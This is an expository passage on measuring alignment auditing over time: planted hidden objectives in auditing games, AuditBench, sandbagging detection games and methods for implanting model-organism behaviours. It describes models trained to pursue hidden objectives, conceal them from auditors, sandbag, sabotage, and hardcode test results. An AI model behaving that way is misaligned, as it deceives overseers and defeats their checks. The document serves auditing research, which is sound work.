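Scores can be much more stable than the circuits themselves. Méloux and colleagues tried seven variants of the circuit search on one task with the instruction-tuned Llama. Six of them produced circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of the prompts, although some of these circuits shared very few edges. Edges missing from a newer release's circuit would therefore be weak evidence that the model had changed, as with SAE latents after refitting.

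MIB's public and hidden test sets also give some indication of how much scores vary. For EAP-IG on inputs, CMD differed by at most 0.01 between the two sets for every model and task that Mueller and colleagues report. CPR on IOI differed by up to 0.17, with 3.20 on the public set and 3.03 on the hidden one for Gemma. Plain EAP varied more, with its CMD for Llama on ARC Easy going from 0.11 to 0.20. These comparisons change only the test prompts, so they leave out the variation from searching for the circuit again.

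### A version of MIB that could be frozen

The best candidate for a rerun is CMD with EAP-IG on inputs, with the prompts, counterfactuals and settings kept fixed. ARC is the most useful task for newer models because it is closer to real use than the others, and Llama's CMD of 0.22 on the Challenge set leaves room for both improvement and decline. IOI scores are already so close to 0 that a rerun could mainly show a decline. MCQA would need more than its current 50 test prompts.

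Each report should give the model's accuracy, the raw logit differences and faithfulness at every circuit size, so that later researchers can summarize the results differently. Repeating the search on the same resampled prompts for both checkpoints would show how large a difference between their scores has to be to be meaningful. GPT-2 and the model with a known circuit can serve as anchor models, since a change in their scores would show that the procedure had changed.

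A rerun of the causal variable track could use DAS as its fixed method for RAVEL and for the answer position in MCQA, with the whole-activation baseline for comparison. The training recipe should stay linear, and training with several seeds would show how much the learned directions vary. The carry variable is a poor choice until someone shows that newer models have one.

Mueller and colleagues intend MIB to change with the field, so a developer would have to save one version and keep using it. The public leaderboard is of limited help for a new checkpoint because it scores circuits for the models included in MIB. To test an unreleased model on hidden prompts, a developer would have to write new prompts or give the organisers access to the model.

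## What do planted-objective auditing games measure?

In SAEBench, AxBench and MIB, researchers choose a concept or task before they test a tool on it. A developer examining a model before release usually doesn't know in advance what to look for. Auditing games come closer to that situation because the investigator doesn't know either. Success depends on the target model, the tools and the investigator's skill, so a difference in scores between two games could come from any of them.

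### The 2025 game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game held at Anthropic in which four teams of human auditors investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Developers use reward models to score a language model's answers during training. The planted objective was meant to make the target do whatever it had learned that reward models prefer, even where users would dislike the result.

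The researchers planted this objective in stages. A language model wrote documents about a fictional Oxford study, which had supposedly found 52 errors that reward models make. According to the documents, reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even when it is inappropriate, and mark down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. Training on the documents gave the target this knowledge but hardly changed its behaviour. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, using example answers and reinforcement learning, and held out the other five. One of the 47 was heavily penalising any admission that such errors affect a model's answers. Training on this error, together with training against hostile questions, taught the target not to reveal its objective.

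The target had learned something more general than 47 separate habits. It also began to exploit the five errors the researchers had held out, although nothing in the later training rewarded this. When its prompt contained a news article about a newly invented error, it sometimes exploited that one too. It did so more often when the article attributed the preference to reward models rather than to another group, such as mathematicians.

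Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the target. Three of them had its weights and samples of its training data, including 4.5 million text sequences, of which one in 10,000 came from the fictional documents. Marks and colleagues asked one of these three teams not to use SAEs. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only send messages to the target. To win, a team had to trace one of the target's odd habits, ending poems with verses about the poem itself, to its exploitation of known reward-model errors, and list more than 90% of those errors.

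The table shows how long each team took to discover that the target contained information about the errors. Working hours are the hours when at least one member was working, and researcher-hours are the total hours worked by all members.

| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Working hours | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | An SAE latent | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | Prefilled answers, then an SAE latent | 11 | 31 |
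| 3 | Weights, data, no SAEs | Prefilled answers and keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Messages only | Did not find it | over 14 | over 70 |

Team 1 was a single researcher, who ran the model on a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the latents active on it. After looking at almost 200 latents, the researcher found one that led to the fictional documents.

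Team 3 relied on prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues it. The team started the answer with a made-up private note, "I should remember not to mention", and some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team found one of the documents by searching the data for a fictional person's name, before it had searched for those terms. Team 4 noticed many odd habits but identified fewer than 15% of them and never found the cause.

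The 90-minute result makes SAEs look faster than they probably are. Marks and colleagues planned only one team with SAEs, but split it in two after one member solved the game before most of the others had woken up. Team 1 was therefore a separate team only because that member was fast.

### Did the SAEs read anything hidden?

Marks and colleagues later tried team 1's sentence in a semantic search, which uses a small separate model to find texts with a similar meaning. The 20th result was one of the fictional documents. This search does not use the target model, so team 1's success is weak evidence that the SAE revealed something hidden inside that model. The latent may have detected only that the sentence and the documents were both about AI behaviour.

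SAEs did better in other tests. A latent for reward-model errors was also active when the target exploited an error, for instance by putting chocolate in a recipe, whereas semantic searches with such examples usually failed. Marks and colleagues conclude that interpretability can help an audit in principle, but that they would need more blinded games to be confident.

The same auditors could not repeat those games on the same target, because anyone who has heard of the Oxford study can search the data for it and finish within minutes. A new game therefore needs new auditors, whose skill may differ, or a new target, which may be easier or harder. Expert auditors are also scarce, and four teams of different sizes are too few to separate the value of a tool from luck.

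### Replacing people with agents

Researchers can rerun an investigator agent as often as they like, because it starts each attempt with no memory of earlier ones. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, Anthropic researchers tested a language model agent on the 2025 target. The agent could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools, and it won 13% of the time. Single agents often fixated on an early guess, so the researchers also ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the win rate to 42%. A repeated report would have to use the same number of agents each time for its scores to be comparable.

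The researchers developed and tested the agent on this same game, so they warn that the results may be unrepresentative. The agents also lost track of long investigations in ways that people would not, so a tool that helps an agent may be less useful to a human auditor, and vice versa.

Researchers elsewhere can use an open copy of the target model. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same fictional documents, but replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

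The copy is harder to audit in at least one respect. When Marks and colleagues had the original target continue a text about a strangely behaving assistant, 11.4% of the continuations revealed information about the reward-model errors. The same method almost never worked on the copy. But a ready-made SAE that had not been trained on the fictional documents had a latent that was active where the copy exploited an error. Nobody ran a game on the copy at the time, so it is unclear whether an auditor would have noticed this latent. A developer who switched from one target to the other would have to start a new series of scores.

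### AuditBench: 56 targets instead of one

A tool that works on one hidden objective may fail on another. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 different planted behaviours. Some show up in nearly every conversation, such as flattering the user. Others appear only in certain contexts. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic employees, and another leans towards Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

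The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript distillation trains the model on conversations in which another model displays the behaviour. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains it on 40,000 documents that describe a fictional AI assistant with the behaviour. Many of the resulting models described their behaviour when asked. Models trained on transcripts did so on about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents did so on about 51%.

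A second stage of training, also done in two ways, made such confessions rarer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used conversations from which a language model had removed every admission. KTO, one of the preference-training methods mentioned earlier, also used confessions as examples of what to avoid, and reduced the confession rate to 1% or 2%. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession gives 56 models.

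The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. In all 13 configurations, it can chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In 12 of them, it also gets another tool. The agent logs its observations and finishes with up to ten guesses, and an LLM judge decides whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. Each configuration has 896 runs because the agent investigates each target 16 times.

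The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best black-box tool. In the most effective tools, a helper model writes many varied prompts, runs the target on all of them and returns the results in one batch. One of these tools has the target write the user's side of a conversation. The model that praises Anthropic staff then tends to invent users who say they work at Anthropic, which reveals the trigger. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs on one transcript-trained version of this model. It rarely found it with chat alone, and no white-box tool helped.

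White-box tools helped mainly on models trained on synthetic documents. One such model is sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turns to specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAEs, and 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. It succeeded in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools.

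Difficulty also depended on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with synthetic documents and SFT, but in 22.2% on models trained with transcripts and KTO. On the second group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These are corrected figures. The KTO training data originally contained an error that taught some models to write the user's next message after their own answer. A check found such text in 20.3% of sampled audit transcripts, nearly all from KTO models. The AuditBench team retrained those models and repeated the experiments. The success rate with chat alone had been about 37% before the correction, so the overall effect was small. But two sets of models are now called AuditBench, so a frozen report has to identify which set was used.

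The scoring is also lenient. An agent succeeds if one of its ten guesses is correct, and all 56 targets have something to find. An agent could guess flattery for every model without lowering its score, whereas false leads in a real audit could waste weeks.

### Why a good tool may not help the agent

AuditBench also tested each tool without the agent, by running it on fixed prompts and having a judge look for evidence of the planted behaviour in the output. Some tools that did well on this static test did not make the agent more successful, a difference Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap.

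One reason is that the agent doesn't use its tools enough. In one configuration, the agent could have the target continue any text outside the usual chat format, but in two thirds of the runs it never did. The automated version of this tool reliably revealed certain behaviours in models trained on documents, but with the plain version the agent found them only about 15% of the time.

Tools can also mislead the agent. Steering a target towards honesty often made it admit to faults it did not have, which the agent then investigated. On the models that were easiest to audit, this lowered the agent's success rate to 11 points below its rate with chat alone.

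In other cases the agent saw the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Another target grows more enthusiastic as a conversation continues. Summaries of its conversations described this behavior, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

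Because of this gap, a tool's score depends on the investigator. If a developer replaces Haiku 4.5 with a stronger model, the SAE configuration may score higher because the new agent interprets latents better, even though the SAE is the same. Static tests avoid this problem, so a report on tools should include them, but they measure only whether the evidence is present, not whether an investigator would recognise it.

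### How much success rates vary by chance

Each run either succeeds or fails. If the true success rate is $p$ and the $n$ runs are independent, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For one target with 16 runs and a 50% success rate, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/16} = 0.125$. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 26% to 74%. The difference between two tools on that target has a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.125 = 0.177$, so the smallest reliable difference is about 35 percentage points, or six runs out of 16.

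The jump from 1 to 8 successes with SAEs is larger than that. But AuditBench has 12 tools and 56 targets, which allows 672 such comparisons, and at the 5% level chance alone could produce about 34 apparent effects. A result for a single target is best treated as a lead to check with more runs.

The overall rates are much more precise. With $p = 0.355$ and $n = 896$, the standard error is 1.6 points, so two such scores differ reliably if they are more than about 4.4 points apart. The best black-box tool leads by 22.5 points, far more than this threshold.

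This calculation treats all 896 runs as independent, but 64 of them concern each behaviour (four models with 16 runs each). If the agent rarely thinks to mention Anthropic, most of the 64 runs on the behaviour with that trigger will fail together, and the last 50 failures add little to what the first few showed. The usual correction replaces $n$ with an effective number of runs:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

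Here $m$ is the number of runs per behaviour and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same behaviour. With $m = 64$ and a hypothetical $\rho$ of 0.3, the 896 runs give about as much information as 45 independent runs, so the standard error rises from 1.6 to 7.1 points.

The right figure depends on the claim. If a developer reruns the same 56 models to check whether their score has changed, 1.6 points is enough, and even slightly too cautious, because differences in difficulty between the targets are the same in both reports and cancel out. For a claim about hidden behaviours in general, the effective sample is the 14 behaviours.

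Suppose a new investigator scores 5 points higher on average, and its gain varies between behaviours with a standard deviation of 15 points. The gain is reliable for these 56 models because it exceeds 4.4 points. Across the 14 behaviours, however, the standard error is $15/\sqrt{14} = 4.0$ points and the 95% interval is ±8.7 points (using a $t$-distribution with 13 degrees of freedom), so the gain could easily disappear on a different set of behaviours.

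### The 2025 target with a new tool

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers studied the original target again using a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which encourages the first copy to describe what the activation contains.

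In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained the tool on general text that excluded the fictional documents, then gave it to an investigator agent that could not search the target's training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that the agent won 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and under 3% of the time without it, even when the agent had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and saw that the tool's description of the activations referred to known reward-model errors.

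This is better evidence for interpretability than team 1's win in 2025, because the agent had no documents to search. The tool started from a copy of the target's weights, which had been through the planting process, but the researchers would do the same when auditing a real model. The tool's descriptions are sometimes false, so the agent has to check them. It is also expensive to train and run.

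SAEs trained on general text did not help. They had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model errors in general. This fits the results from the July 2025 agents, which succeeded with an SAE trained on the fictional documents and failed with one trained without them. The latent in the open copy is a partial exception, though no auditor has shown that it leads to the answer.

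Giving an agent more data can lower its score on an unchanged target. Agents that could search only the data containing the fictional documents often looked for "reward model" and found the answer almost immediately, and the new tool did not improve their results. Agents that could also search data from later training stages did worse because they mostly searched that data.

The single agents of July 2025 won 13% of the time, and those of May 2026 won 12% to 15%. These rates can't be meaningfully compared, because the 2026 agents ran on a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with different software and no training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose that model because it had no knowledge of the 2025 paper. They also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the target's internals, and adjusted them until the grader agreed with their own marks on 22 reports. The comparison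 between agents with and without the tool is still sound, because these conditions were the same for both.

The agent also has the problem of interpreting the tool's evidence. *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B*, a post from May 2026, tried the tool on AuditBench's 56 models and on 28 more that had not been trained against confessing. After KTO, one batch of descriptions was almost never enough to name the correct behaviour, although individual descriptions pointed to it about as well as before.

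### Games that include innocent models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. In this game, led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to tell which ones. The game included harmless models because an auditor who flags every sandbagging model may simply be flagging every model.

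The auditors could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging. Black-box methods failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model well. Probes looked more promising, but behaviours that the opposing team had planted could make their results misleading. Training a model on a single correct example of the test task consistently restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

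*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with easier targets. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide the sabotage, and flagged neither of two harmless models. Two harmless models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. An auditor who wrongly flagged 30% of harmless models would still clear both about half the time ($0.7^2 = 0.49$).

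AuditBench could add this check with fairly little extra work. Its 56 models share one base model, and further versions of that model with ordinary training and no planted behaviour would serve as controls. The agent would then need to be allowed to report that it had found nothing.

### Later methods and moving baselines

AuditBench has become a common test for new auditing methods. In *Introspection Adapters* (April 2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained a small add-on, a LoRA adapter, that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. They built hundreds of models with known behaviours from one base model, then trained a single adapter on all of them to describe each one's behaviours correctly. AuditBench's agent succeeded in 59% of runs with this adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best white-box method.

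In Shenoy and colleagues' own comparison, the improvement to 59% was six points, which is more than chance would usually produce on these 56 models. The 59% is only one point above the 58.0% in AuditBench's corrected results, but that comparison isn't fair because the two sets of baselines differ. It is safest to rerun the old baseline with every new report, as suggested for MIB.

The adapter found less on targets whose behaviours are part of a larger pattern. On the open copy of the 2025 target, it revealed 16 of the 52 reward-model habits, while the same questions revealed two without it. Its answers never described the objective behind those habits. On the UK sandbagging models, 33.0% of its answers described some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% on similar AuditBench models that do not sandbag. Such answers are a useful warning sign, but false alarms are too common to conclude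 from them that a model is sandbagging.

An adapter is also specific to one base model. The main version drew on categories containing nearly 600 trained models, and a developer would have to build a similar collection for each new base model. Shenoy and colleagues also tested an adapter on a behaviour that was already in the base model before this process started, as any unplanned fault in a new release would be. The adapter described the behaviour in 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% when they added it afterwards.

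Other methods compare the target with a model that lacks the behaviour. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces one method that keeps only the strongest direction in each matrix of weight changes, and another that exaggerates the differences between the two models' token predictions. The weight-based method did much better than earlier methods on AuditBench models trained on documents, but stayed close to the baseline on those trained on transcripts. Testing only on models trained on documents would have made the method look like a general solution.

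Some researchers change the target models but keep the same investigator. *Distill to Detect* (2026) describes a way to amplify a suspected bias, such as a hidden preference for a brand of soft drink. It uses AuditBench's agent and scoring rule on the model before and after amplification, so any difference in success rate comes from the amplification or from chance. This is the right design for testing a method, but the success rates cannot be added to a series based on the 56 original models.

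Selecting targets can have a similar effect. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had excluded six other candidates that did not show their planted behaviour clearly enough. This was reasonable, particularly since they set the criteria in advance, but the result is not comparable with a percentage over all 56 models. A method that works 65% of the time would also succeed on all seven in about one attempt out of 20.

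### What frozen targets can track

A developer can track progress in auditing tools by storing the corrected AuditBench models, the agent's prompts, the judge and the investigator model, Haiku 4.5. However, Anthropic may retire Haiku 4.5, just as OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o mini. Running a second investigator with downloadable weights alongside it from the start would let the series of measurements continue.

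Developers can also use the same models to measure each new checkpoint's skill as an investigator, by replacing Haiku 4.5 with the checkpoint. This matters to a developer that relies on its own models to audit their successors. The answers are public, so the result is meaningful only if the checkpoint has not already learned them.

A new checkpoint can score better without being better at interpretability. Suppose an old checkpoint succeeds in 36% of runs with chat alone and 40% with SAEs, and a new one succeeds in 60% and 70%. Most of the improvement comes from asking better questions. The benefit of the SAEs has grown from 4 points to 10, but this 6-point increase combines the errors of four scores. With 896 runs for each score, the increase would have to exceed about 6.3 points to be reliable, even for these particular targets. Running every investigator both with and without white-box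 tools is still worthwhile, because otherwise nobody can separate progress in questioning from progress in interpretability.

None of these scores would show whether the new release itself had become harder to audit, because the 56 targets would still be versions of Llama 3.3 70B. To find out, the developer would have to plant the behaviours in the new release.

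## Can the same objective be planted in each new checkpoint?

Anyone with a model's weights can train a hidden behaviour into it, so a developer could build a new auditing game for every release. A fair comparison between two releases requires games that differ only in the checkpoint. If the behaviour is stronger in one release, or the training leaves clearer traces there, the audit's success rate can change even if both releases are equally easy to interpret.

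### Planting a behaviour step by step

*The Model Organism Lottery*, from July 2026, describes a procedure that a developer could repeat. The researchers first choose a trigger and a reaction. In one of their three behaviours, the model mentions submarines whenever military matters come up, and in another it favours Italian dishes when the topic is food. The third is a set of eight false facts about baking cakes, such as an oven temperature of 450°F and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.

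The quirk expression rate measures how strongly a model shows the trained behaviour. It is the share of 435 relevant prompts on which an LLM judge finds the behaviour in the model's response. One version of OLMo2-1B, a small open model, repeated the false baking facts on 30.6% of the prompts. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.306 \times 0.694/435} = 0.022$, so a difference between two models with rates near 30% is reliable only if it exceeds about 6 percentage points. The rate before training also matters. It was 3% for the baking facts but 21% for submarines, which an ordinary model sometimes mentions in military answers.

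If the rate is too high or too low, the researchers change the learning rate or the number of training examples. Different models can need very different amounts of training. With one method, the submarine behaviour took 3,040 examples to reach 77% on OLMo2-1B, but 448 to reach 72% on Gemma 3 1B. A frozen recipe should therefore fix the target rate and the rule for reaching it, and let the number of examples vary.

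The behaviour also should not appear in unrelated conversations. On 1,000 prompts without the trigger, the trained models in the main results showed the reaction 0.14% of the time on average, and never more than 1%. The researchers also had a language model try to guess the behaviour from ordinary answers alone. If it guesses correctly, an auditor needs no interpretability tool. The researchers excluded the submarine models trained on synthetic documents because they failed this check. Only models that pass these checks go on to the audit.

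The judge that measures strength has to stay the same between releases, or the target rate will mean something different. The judge agreed with known labels 99% of the time on the false baking facts and 89% on the Italian food preference, which is more subjective. False facts are therefore probably the safer choice for a test whose judge may eventually have to be replaced.

### Seven ways to plant the same behaviour

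The researchers planted the three behaviours in OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, making 61 models, including repeats. Six of their seven methods finetune a finished model using transcripts, synthetic documents or DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, repeats the DPO stage of OLMo's original post-training after changing or adding less than 2.5% of its roughly 378,000 preference pairs. For each behaviour and base model, almost all versions had expression rates within 6 points of the integrated version.

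They then tried four white-box tools: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The logit lens turns an activation from an intermediate layer directly into token predictions, and the Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for changes between layers. In the main experiments, they applied all four tools to the difference between the planted model's activations and those of an earlier version without the behaviour.

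Although the behaviours were about equally strong, some versions were much easier to read than others. The researchers also made 96 more models by distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. The table shows how often a language model correctly identified the behaviour from the activation oracle's descriptions.

| How the model acquired the behaviour | Correct identifications |
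|---|---|
| Direct training, average | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| Distillation from a trained model, average | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a model trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a model trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a model trained with DPO | 5.6% |

When the researchers kept the method the same but generated new synthetic data for the submarine behaviour, the resulting models were consistently harder to read, though they expressed the behaviour at about the same rate. Someone who regenerated the data for each release could mistake this effect for a change in the model.

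Reshuffling the same data, by contrast, had little effect. The researchers trained the OLMo baking models on three orderings, and the scores varied much less between orderings than between methods. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because they repeated only the baking behaviour, on which the tools generally scored poorly, and scores near zero have little room to vary.

Results were less predictable on a different architecture. Oracles and steering ranked the training methods in a similar order on OLMo and Gemma for Italian food, but the rankings differed substantially for the baking facts. Scores also depended on which layer the tools read, so a recipe needs a rule for choosing layers when a new model has a different number of them.

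### Comparing releases with a fixed recipe

A fixed recipe with stored data seems fairly repeatable on one architecture. A developer could plant the same behaviour at the same strength in two releases that share an architecture, and treat a large change in the audit's success rate as a sign that the releases differ. Training at least three copies per release would show how much the rate varies by chance, which nobody has yet measured for a behaviour that the tools detect well.

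The score still depends on how the developer planted the behaviour. Suppose that, from one release to the next, audit success falls from 60% to 45% on models trained with transcripts but rises from 15% to 30% on models with integrated training. Neither change alone shows whether the new release is easier to audit. It would be safer to plant each behaviour in several ways and claim a general change only if the results mostly agree. Agreement is weaker evidence if the architecture has changed, because the training recipe may suit the new design better or worse.

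The developer also has to decide whether auditors may compare the planted model with the clean one. The comparison makes the task easier, but a real auditor has no copy of the release that lacks only the unknown fault. Without the comparison, oracles scored about the same on every OLMo version of the Italian food behaviour, but with it their scores differed greatly. A report that includes only scores obtained with the comparison could therefore show a change that would make no difference to a real audit.

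### Published models may not show their documented behaviour

Reusing published model organisms saves the work of planting a behaviour, but the models still need to be checked. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* screened 13 AuditBench models before testing its own method on them. These models were built on Qwen3-14B, which is smaller than the Llama 3.3 70B used in AuditBench's main results. All 13 had learned their behaviour from transcripts and were then trained with KTO not to confess it.

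The researchers preregistered two criteria. A model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. The 95% interval for the difference between its rate and that of the unmodified Qwen3-14B also had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. For example, a model that flattered users in 90% of its answers would fail if the unmodified model did so in 80%.

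Seven of the 13 passed, including the models that invent citations, cheat on programming tests, or criticise AI laws. The six that failed were meant to flatter users, defer to them, promote themselves, favour Russia, hide messages in synthetic data, or write reward functions that a model could exploit.

Planting may still have worked in some of the six. Sheshadri and colleagues found that every one of their 56 Llama models showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the untrained model did, but that is a weaker requirement, and they used a different base model and different prompts. If an auditor fails to find a hidden loyalty to Russia, the reason may be that the model doesn't show it often enough. Anyone who reuses these models should measure how often each one shows its planted behaviour and report that rate beside the audit result.

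The strength of the planted behaviours could also explain part of the differences within AuditBench, which did not match expression rates across training methods. When a developer replants the behaviours in a new release, some may fail the strength check after passing it in the old one. A fair comparison would use only the behaviours that pass in both releases.

### Why planted behaviours can be easy to find

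Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each planted model and its original on 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{planted}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

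Here $j$ is the token position and $N$ is the number of texts. The average often pointed to the topic of the training data, which would be unexpected if training had changed the model only where the behaviour is relevant. For a model trained on false baking facts, "Culinary" was one of the most likely tokens the average translated into. When the researchers added the average to this model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about a method for baking cakes.

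They gave these results to an investigator agent, which could also chat with both models. This agent was more than twice as good as chat-only agents at identifying the general aim of the training, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

The likely cause is overfitting. Every training example is about the same subject, so the model can reduce its training error by always favouring that subject, and there are no examples about other subjects to penalise this. To test this explanation, Minder and colleagues removed the average difference from the planted models' activations. Predictions became worse on the planted data and better on unrelated text, which suggests that the shift had improved predictions on the training examples but worsened them elsewhere.

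This is the main objection to replanting. A fault that develops during ordinary training comes from a large, varied mix of data, so it may not leave such a trace. A tool could do well in every auditing game by detecting the trace and still miss a natural fault. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit for this reason. An easy test could still track changes if planting made the behaviour equally easy to find in every checkpoint, but the differences between OLMo and Gemma suggest it may not.

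### Making planted behaviours harder to find

One answer is to mix unrelated data into the training. Minder and colleagues found that this mostly removed the shift but sometimes weakened the planted behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* later kept the behaviour about equally strong with and without mixing, and found no consistent benefit. In eight comparisons on OLMo, mixing made the oracles much less accurate in two, much more accurate in two, and changed their accuracy little in the other four. The mixed versions often needed more examples of the behaviour to reach the same strength, which may have cancelled out some of the effect of mixing.

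Integrated training is closer to how a natural fault might arise, because the model learns the behaviour alongside hundreds of thousands of ordinary examples. Models trained this way were among the two hardest to read with oracles and steering in nearly every case. The researchers expect behaviours planted earlier in training to be even harder to read, but they did not test this.

Distillation from a DPO-trained model was about as hard to detect and required far fewer resources. The student learns the behaviour only from another model's ordinary answers, so it may not pick up the unnatural style of the original training data. This method also suits a frozen benchmark, because a developer can store one teacher's answers and train every new checkpoint on them. The teacher should have a different base model from the checkpoints. Models with the same base can pass on traits through seemingly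 unrelated outputs, and all the distillation results come from pairs with different architectures.

A harder test is not necessarily more realistic, and it can be too hard to be useful. If auditors identify 5% of the behaviours in one release, the score can't fall much in the next. A suite with both easy and hard versions could show change in either direction.

Researchers can also test tools on known natural faults. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes claims to have run code that it did not run. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* tests for a suspected behaviour by training a small share of a LoRA's weights on examples of it, on the theory that a model learns a behaviour faster if it already has the tendency. Training 5% of the weights produced 64% of the effect of training all of them for false claims about code, and 0% for two behaviours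 that an earlier search had not found in the model. Such tests give useful evidence that a tool works beyond planted behaviours, but they cannot replace planted behaviours in a repeated test because the next release may not have the same fault.

### Planted rules with exact answers

In most auditing games, an LLM judge decides whether the investigator has described the behaviour correctly. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this by planting rules whose consequences a program can check. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions about buying cars, choosing films or flagging policy violations. Each input describes ten properties, such as a car's price, colour and condition, but the rule depends on only one to four of them. One of the simplest rules might be to buy the car if it is used.

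Each rule is a decision tree, which checks one property at a time until it reaches an answer. After training on 100,000 examples, a model passed if it followed its rule on at least 95% of 2,000 new inputs. Between 88% and 92% of the models trained in the standard way passed, and the researchers retrained the others with new random seeds. The planted rules are therefore almost equally strong in every model, and confirming this requires no judge.

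The investigator sees ten of the model's decisions and, in some versions of the test, the output of one tool. It writes a rule, and a second language model uses that rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs. The score is the share of correct predictions.

Zhong and colleagues also trained a third of the models to give the true reason for each decision, a third to give a false reason based on irrelevant properties, and a third to give no reason. The table shows the average accuracy in percent.

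| What the investigator sees | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Decisions and the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Decisions and SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

Relevance patching works backwards from the decision to estimate how much each part of the input contributed. It helped in all three conditions, but asking the model worked better when its explanations were truthful. SAE latents did not help. Their descriptions often gave the input's topic, such as cars, and revealed little about which properties affected the decision.

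A developer could plant the same rules in each new checkpoint and report how much a tool improves accuracy over the ten decisions alone. With 240 models per condition, as in the table, a difference between two checkpoints' accuracies would have to be about 4 points to be reliable. Using the same rules in both would probably lower this threshold. Much smaller tests are too noisy, since the same investigator scored 83.5% in one run on four models and 77.3% in another.

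OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, which applies the written rules, in January 2027. Asking the investigator to write its rule as code would remove the need for a replacement model, because a program could then apply the rule exactly.

This setup gives exact answers but is less realistic. The properties that matter are always among ten stated in the input, while a real hidden objective could depend on something nobody has listed. The models are also narrowly finetuned. When Zhong and colleagues mixed in general text or instruction data, the other white-box tools still did little better than the ten decisions alone, but they might perform differently on a natural fault.

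### Who could do this with a closed model

Only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can run the full test on a closed model. Some companies let customers finetune their models through an online service, so an outside researcher could plant a behaviour that way. But without access to the activations, the researcher could only test black-box tools.

A behaviour can be planted by instruction, without training. But in *The Model Organism Lottery*, models that were only instructed to show a behaviour also showed it on up to 12.5% of unrelated prompts, and oracles found it unusually easily. Such a test would provide little evidence about behaviours stored in a model's weights.

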